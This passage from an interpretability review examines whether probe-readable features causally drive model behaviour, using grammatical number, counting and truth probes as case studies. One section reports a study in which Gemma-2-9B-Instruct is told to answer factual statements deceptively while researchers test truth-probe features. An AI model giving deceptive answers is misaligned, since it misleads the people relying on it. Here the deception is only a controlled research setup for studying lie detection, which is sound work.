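| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing a plural feature has a larger effect than adding one. Across the three models, only one of the embedding features that affected the verb was more active for singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. The scarcity of singular features is weak evidence for this, because feature activations are normally zero or positive, and an autoencoder can represent a two-way contrast with one feature for the less common value.

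For these prompts, the strengths of Pythia's eight plural features add up to 3.6 for removal but only 0.8 for addition. If the effects were independent, neither sum should be far above 1. Pythia seems to produce a plural verb only when several plural features occur together, and to default to the singular otherwise. In Llama, the sums are 0.67 for removal and 0.84 for addition, so there is little support for a default singular in that model.

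In this study, gradients of the model's own output were an unreliable way to find features with strong effects. When the subject was inside a relative clause, a search among the 60 features with the strongest gradient effects found only one of three plural features, although changing either of the other two also had a strong effect. In the larger models, selecting embedding features by gradient missed important ones, so Solinsky and Pakhomov had to test every embedding feature.

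Some information is present at tokens where it makes the model's prediction worse. When the main subject is plural, Pythia copies one plural feature to every token of the relative clause that follows. In "The boys that the mother", this feature pushes the model towards a plural verb, although the next verb should agree with "mother". Removing the feature from the last token strengthened the model's preference for a singular verb.

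### A truth probe and the model's answers

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked whether the features a truth probe relies on also drive a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to respond deceptively with "True" or "False". At layer 20, the probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly.

They ranked 16,384 SAE features in two ways. One ranking used the size of $w \cdot v_k$, which measures how well feature $k$'s direction $v_k$ matches the probe's. The other used the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's activation. The two top-16 lists shared two features, and the two top-200 lists shared 22. The overlap was 11 to 14% at every list size they tested, and the rank correlation was 0.10.

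The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller when the researchers derived the rankings from half of the statements and tested on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

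Neither ranking accounts for how active a feature is, so both measure sensitivity rather than contribution. In a further comparison, Tiwari and colleagues trained a mask to reproduce the probe's score from a few features, using each feature's match with the probe multiplied by its activation. The table compares sets of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
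|---|---|---|
| Selected by the mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest in the probe's ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing the mask's 16 features, even though the mask was chosen without information about the model's output. The study is strong evidence against ranking features by probe weights alone, but it is not evidence against scores that include activations, such as gradient-times-activation scores. As in the ablations for Concept-Targeted Attribution, features picked for their match with the probe changed the probe's score more readily than the model's output.

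The influential features may simply favour the answer "True", whether or not the statement is true. In a run with 800 statements, Gemma answered "True" 710 times before any features were removed. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. If the features convey whether a statement is true, removing them should also shrink the difference between the model's preference for "True" on true statements and its preference for "True" on false ones.

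### Influence without a readable count

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count one to ten black shapes on a grid. Each grid square is a token, and a special token, CLS, collects information about the whole image. The researchers copied token vectors between pairs of images (activation patching) and trained linear probes to read the total count from a single vector.

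Huang and Chang used a pair of images, one with only object A and the other with the same A and an object B. In the middle layers, they copied the vector at A from the two-object image into the one-object image. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although A was the same in both images. Probes read the count poorly from object tokens in these layers. In the last layers, probe accuracy on object tokens exceeded 90%, but copying their vectors no longer changed the answer. For the CLS token, probe accuracy was already about 90% in the middle layers, but copying its vector changed the answer only in the last layers.

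The probes had a harder task than the copying test, which may help explain their poor results in the middle layers. They had to name one of ten exact counts, with about 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers, while copying only had to change the model's answer from 1 to 2. When the source image had three objects, copying the rectangle's vector into an image with only the rectangle gave an answer of 2, never 3. The vector may carry something like "there are more objects" without the exact total. A probe trained only to distinguish one object from two would be a fairer comparison.

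The architecture explains some of the lack of effect in the last layers. If the classifier reads only the CLS token, the final layer's outputs at other positions cannot affect the answer. But in an example with four objects, copying the rectangle already had no effect in the last three layers, even though attention could still have carried information to the CLS token from all but the final layer's output. Huang and Chang tested 20 image pairs on one model and found the same general pattern.

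### Incomplete removal and collateral damage

An intervention supports a conclusion about grammatical number only if it changes number and little else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both requirements in BERT. In "the boy with the keys [hidden verb] the door", the method should change the number of "boy" in the hidden verb's vector without changing information about the number of "keys". Separately trained probes measured both properties before and after the change. Completeness is 1 if the target property changes exactly as intended, and selectivity is 1 if the other property stays the same.

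The table gives the results for the last layer, at the setting that best balances the two for each method.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| INLP (erases number) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE (erases number) | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep (reverses number) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Gradient-based edits (reverse number) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 |

For an erased property with two values, completeness is $1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the probability that the separate probe assigns to "singular". A score of 0.33 means that this probe still assigned a probability of about 83% to one of the two values on average. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the vector across their boundaries to the opposite number. The gradient-based methods build on Giulianelli and colleagues' edit and use a probe with a hidden layer. They disturb the other noun's number the most.

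Erasing a linear direction can leave the property behind. In the earlier vector $(s+d,\ d)$, for example, the second dimension is a suppressor variable and the probe's weights are (1, −1). Projecting out the weights gives $(s/2+d,\ s/2+d)$. With $s$ equal to ±1 and $d$ equal to ±3, both entries are 3.5, 2.5, −2.5 or −3.5. A logistic regression on these values does no better than guessing, so INLP stops. But each combination of signal and distractor still has its own value, so a probe with a hidden layer can read the signal, and BERT's later layers may be able to as well, since they are also nonlinear.

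Collateral damage arises partly because properties are correlated in real text. The subject and a nearby noun often have the same number, so a probe for one can learn to use evidence about the other, and removing the probe's direction removes both. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the erased labels back and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but reached only 74% for dependency relations, so erasing the relations had also removed other information.

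Canby and colleagues found that gradient-based edits were the most reliable intervention method in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. INLP was among the least reliable in nearly all layers. When a method's effects vary across layers, the variation may therefore partly reflect how well the method works in each layer rather than where the model uses the property.

The size of an effect also depends on what the method is designed to do. BERT chose the correct verb in 98.6% of the test sentences, and AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. Even if INLP erased the information perfectly, BERT would only be reduced to guessing, and its accuracy would fall about half as far. A smaller effect from INLP therefore doesn't show that BERT uses the information less.

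### Unnatural states and backup pathways

No English sentence contains a noun like "boy" with its number removed. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure methods score poorly on completeness partly because the separate probes were not trained on such vectors. BERT's later layers weren't either, so if BERT fails after an erasure, it may have lost information it needed or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar input. Reversing the number avoids part of the problem, since "boys" does exist. Copying a vector from a real sentence does too, but the copied vector can still clash with its new surroundings, as when an object token from a two-object image ends up in an image with one.

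Tiwari and colleagues checked that Gemma still answered "True" or "False" after every ablation and that its next-token probabilities changed little overall. These checks rule out a general breakdown of the output, but an unusual vector could still make Gemma switch from one valid answer to the other.

Backup pathways make negative results hard to interpret. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to the subject in a single layer, accuracy hardly changed. They found the dependence only when they blocked a range of layers. Erasing number from the hidden verb's vector in the lower layers also has little effect, presumably because later attention steps supply it again. Huang and Chang give a similar explanation for why copying the CLS token's middle-layer vector had no effect even though it contained the count: object tokens may still have been adding information to the CLS token.

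Erasing grammatical number from the vectors at "a" and "horse" separately can miss that BERT relies on at least one of them, just as hiding one word at a time can. Erasing it from both at once would reveal the dependence. In a long sentence, number could be encoded in many more places, and each additional erasure damages more of the other information in the vectors and takes the model further from its normal states.
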